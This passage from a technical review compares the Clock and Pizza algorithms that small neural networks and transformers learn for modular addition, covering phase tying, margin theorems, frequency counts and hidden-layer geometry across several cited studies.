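Suppose first that the two inputs have separate weights, and that α and β are independent and evenly spread around the circle. Every term that contains a phase then averages to zero over the neurons. Only the first one remains, and the N neurons together contribute

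(NA²B/2) · cos(ω(a+b−c)).

These logits depend only on a + b − c, as in a Clock.

Now tie the weights, so that u = v and α = β. The terms in 2a − c and 2b − c no longer average out, because their phases are zero in every neuron, and the total is the same as in the networks of He and colleagues with a shared input vector:

NA²B · cos²(πk(a−b)/p) · cos(ω(a+b−c)).

The strength of the wave now depends on a − b, as in a Pizza.

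There are networks in between. If α is evenly spread and α − β varies symmetrically around zero, the factor in front of NA²B · cos(ω(a+b−c)) is

½ + ½r · cos(ω(a−b)),

where r is the average of cos(α − β) over the neurons. Tied weights have r = 1 and independent phases have r = 0. Here is the factor at p = 23 and k = 1 (the formulas and values are own calculations):

| Difference a − b | Tied weights | α − β spread over ±90° | Independent phases |
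|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

When the phases are independent, the result doesn't require a squaring activation. With any activation function, shifting α and β absorbs the inputs a and b, so the average over all phases can depend only on a + b − c. For ReLU neurons, this average is again a cosine that peaks at the right answer (own calculation).

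The comparison covers logits but not circuits. In the Clock that Nanda and colleagues found, attention multiplies the two inputs' coordinates. The quadratic network has no attention and gets its products by squaring a sum. Yet if the version with independent phases read its inputs from cosine embeddings, it would have a gradient symmetricity of 0, the same as an exact Clock (own calculation). Clock-like measurements therefore don't show which part of a network does the multiplying.

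### What the margin and early training favour

Each of the table's three columns averages ½ over the 23 possible differences. A neuron's average margin also doesn't depend on α − β, so early training, which raises the average margin, doesn't favor any column.

The two networks do differ on their worst input pairs. If both use all the frequencies with the same number of neurons and the same amplitudes, the tied network's smallest logit gap is half the other's, because the tied network has false peaks at 2a and 2b. The margin theorem also implies that a maximum-margin network has the same logit gap for every input pair and equal logits for all the wrong answers. A network with tied weights can't meet these conditions, because the contribution of the neurons at each frequency k to the logits is scaled by cos²(πk(a−b)/p). The theorem therefore favours Clock-like logits (own calculation).

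But the theorem can do this only because it allows networks to give the two inputs different weights. If the architecture ties these weights, no network can reach the maximum, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the remaining networks is best.

In the results on early training, the assumed architecture also determines whether the logits are Clock-like or Pizza-like. With separate weights, adding one angle to α, another to β and their sum to the output phase leaves the equations unchanged. Uniformly random starting phases therefore produce independent final phases, and with enough neurons the logits are Clock-like. With tied weights, α = β throughout training and the logits are Pizza-like (own calculation).

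Neither assumption fits a transformer exactly. A transformer uses one embedding table for both inputs, and when attention is constant it also gives them equal weight, which is close to tying u and v. Standard attention can weight the inputs differently for each pair, and neither set of theorems covers that case.

### One abstract algorithm for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues question how different the two algorithms are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

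The exact Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders for smaller moduli that share no factors. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. It is the only number in both of the cosets {3, 10, 17, …} and {10, 23, 36, …}.

A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate cosets, sets of residues that lie next to each other on a neuron's wave. At p = 59 and frequency 15, a step of 4 residues moves the wave by only 1/59 of a turn, because 15 × 4 = 60. Residues 4 apart therefore get nearly the same value around the wave's peak. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Zhong and colleagues' published constant-attention transformer. (Zhong and colleagues list frequency 15 as 44, since 59 − 44 = 15.) In the abstract algorithm, each frequency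 narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the output layer adds up several frequencies to find the candidate that fits them all.

The evidence comes from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of fully connected layers, and transformers, both with one to four layers. They were trained across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten random seeds for each setting. In a large part of the grid, all ten networks still had 100% accuracy after their neurons' inputs were replaced with fitted cosines. In the MLPs, a cosine in a plus a cosine in b was enough in every layer. In the transformers, this was enough in the first layer, but later layers also contained waves in a + b.

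The evidence from composite moduli is mixed. With a modulus of 66, networks of every kind preferred some frequencies that give exact cosets. With a modulus of 91, 100,000 MLPs used all the frequencies about equally often. McCracken and colleagues say the result for 91 led them to the idea of approximate cosets.

They also offer an explanation for some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside because their embeddings weren't circular. Plotting two directions in the embeddings against each other gives a circle if they belong to the same frequency, and a more complicated curve if they belong to different frequencies. Non-circular plots can therefore come from ordinary cosines, although the detailed example is a single network with a modulus of 91.

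The abstract algorithm can't explain why a transformer becomes a Clock or a Pizza. Any cosine is positive on runs of neighbouring residues, so a ReLU applied to it responds to an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues rely on this in their proof and note that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. The abstract algorithm therefore adds little to the finding that the weights are cosines, and it doesn't predict how the logits depend on a − b. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can differ greatly, and compare them to different programs that carry out the same search procedure.

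### How many frequencies are enough

The more specific prediction concerns the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues model the logits as a sum of K equally strong waves with randomly chosen frequencies. They ask how large K must be for the right logit to exceed every wrong one by more than a share g of its own height, with probability at least q. Their answer is

K > 2[ln p − ln(2 − 2q)] / (ln(π/g) − 1).

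With g = 0.156 and q = ½, the formula simplifies to K > ln p, or K > 4.5 at p = 89. They point out that this matches the number of frequencies in their networks at that modulus. But the match depends on g, which they chose for convenience. If the gap has to be half the height of the right logit, the formula gives 10.7 (own calculation). They say it isn't clear which values describe real networks.

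Although the paper presents the formula as a theorem, its appendix calls the argument a heuristic. The argument replaces each cosine with a parabola near its peak, treats the random frequencies as a random point in a K-dimensional cube, and estimates the volume in which some wrong answer comes too close. It also drops a factor when approximating that volume, which makes the threshold conservative. For five frequencies at p = 89 and the same g, the volume estimate gives a success rate of over 90%, although the formula guarantees only 50% (own calculation).

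The logarithmic growth has better support than the constants. Logarithmic curves fitted the average number of frequencies well in MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and in transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013. But the formula gives a number of frequencies that is enough for a chosen gap, and doesn't show that training stops at that number.

### The geometry of the hidden layer

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that transformers with constant attention and transformers with standard attention implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock doesn't occur naturally in practice.

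They study the inputs to the ReLU for all the neurons at one frequency. Each of the p² input pairs gives a point with one coordinate per neuron. If every neuron's input is a cosine in a plus a cosine in b, the phases α and β determine the shape these points form. When α = β in every neuron, the points fill a disc, as the midpoints do in Pizza. When the phases are independent, the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. A Clock would instead put them on a circle, at the angle of a + b.

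They then looked at the two main transformers of Zhong and colleagues. In both, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance at the frequencies they examined, and the points formed a disc. This was true even of the standard-attention network, which Zhong and colleagues had classified as a Clock. In a network that concatenated its embeddings, four directions each explained about 25% of the variance, as on a torus.

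If the neurons have equal amplitudes, the first two directions should explain a share (1 + r)/2 of the variance, where r is the number from the quadratic calculation. A share above 99% then means r is above 0.98, and a share of 50% means r is 0 (own calculation). In the standard-attention network, the neurons at the frequency examined therefore had almost tied input phases.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained many networks at p = 59 on 90% of the table. They give the number as 703 for each of four architectures in the appendix, but as 703 in total in the main text. For each neuron, they recorded the input pair that activated it most, which lies near the line a = b when the phases are nearly equal. In networks that added the embeddings, the pairs lay on this line. They were spread out slightly with constant attention, somewhat more with standard attention, and widely in networks that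 concatenated the embeddings. On a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical, the two kinds of attention differed from each other by 0.02 to 0.03, and each differed from the concatenating networks by 0.17 to 0.21.

This is good evidence that standard attention usually leaves the input phases close together. The claim that Clocks don't occur is weaker, for several reasons:

- The theorem starts from neurons whose inputs are a cosine in a plus a cosine in b, and this rules out the products that define a Clock. The claim then depends on how well that description fits. In the standard-attention networks, some first-layer neurons also had a term in a + b, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.
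- Their test for holes in a cloud of points can mistake a ring with a small hole for a disc. They noticed this in the logits, where discs that they checked by hand turned out to be such errors.
- The measurements of Zhong and colleagues still separate the two kinds of attention on average. For gradient symmetricity, the difference between the two distributions was 0.77, which the paper's own table labels as very or extremely strong. The text nevertheless says that the two are very close on every measurement.

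The two sets of results can both be correct. A disc describes the neurons' inputs for the actual embeddings. Gradient symmetricity also reflects how attention would change if an embedding moved, so a network can have a disc and still score far below 1 (own inference). Yip and colleagues found that small waves at twice the frequency can also even out the logits of a network that adds its embeddings.

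*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of transformers that learn modular multiplication, still presents Clock and Pizza as two solutions to modular addition and also cites the proposal of McCracken and colleagues.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained with different learning rules at p = 31 did not produce Pizza logits, though this does not establish which circuits they contain. Clock waves explain 81% of the variance even in artificial Pizza logits, so the test measures how much the fit improves when Pizza waves are added. The improvement was 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits but at most 0.0012 for the trained networks, about the same as for noise. The networks' distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the range for Pizza.

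### What a predictive theory would have to include

A theory that predicts the algorithm would have to cover how attention develops during training. The attention scores depend on a product of the query matrix, the key matrix and two copies of the embedding matrix. If all the weights start small, the scores are close to zero and both inputs get nearly equal attention. A transformer with standard attention then starts out much like one with constant attention (own inference). This would fit the Pizza-like pattern that Zhong and colleagues saw early in the training of a network that later became a Clock. It would also mean that the small-weight approximation behind the early-training results breaks down just when attention begins to matter.

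The shared embedding table pushes the phases α and β together. To explain which algorithm a transformer learns, a theory must predict the spread of α − β. The two-layer theories either let random starting phases determine this spread or set it to zero. Measurements of the spread already exist for networks that add the input embeddings, combine them with attention, or concatenate them.

McCracken and colleagues found that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs use all the available frequencies, but that adding either a learned embedding table or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. They say they don't know why.

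The earlier weight decay calculation suggests a reason. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, which has homogeneity degree 2, weight decay doesn't penalise extra frequencies. Adding an embedding table or another hidden layer raises the degree to 3, the same as in the quadratic network, and weight decay then favours fewer frequencies. More layers should reduce the number further, and McCracken and colleagues found slightly fewer frequencies in deeper networks. This remains a hypothesis, since the calculation compares possible networks and doesn't model their training (own inference).

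At finite width, neurons with independent phases cancel imperfectly and leave noise. At p = 23, this noise is about 12% of the gap between the right and wrong logits with 47 neurons per frequency, and about 37% with five (own calculation). McCracken and colleagues also found that traces of a second frequency faded as they widened the hidden layer from 512 to 16,384 neurons. At a modulus of 91, about a quarter of their MLP runs contained neurons that combined several multiples of one frequency. A network that used frequency 2 was also less likely to use 1 or 4, so the frequencies weren't independent.

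Width also affects the choice of algorithm. A theory that derived the spread of α − β from the attention rate and the width could be tested directly against the boundary that Zhong and colleagues mapped between Clock and Pizza.
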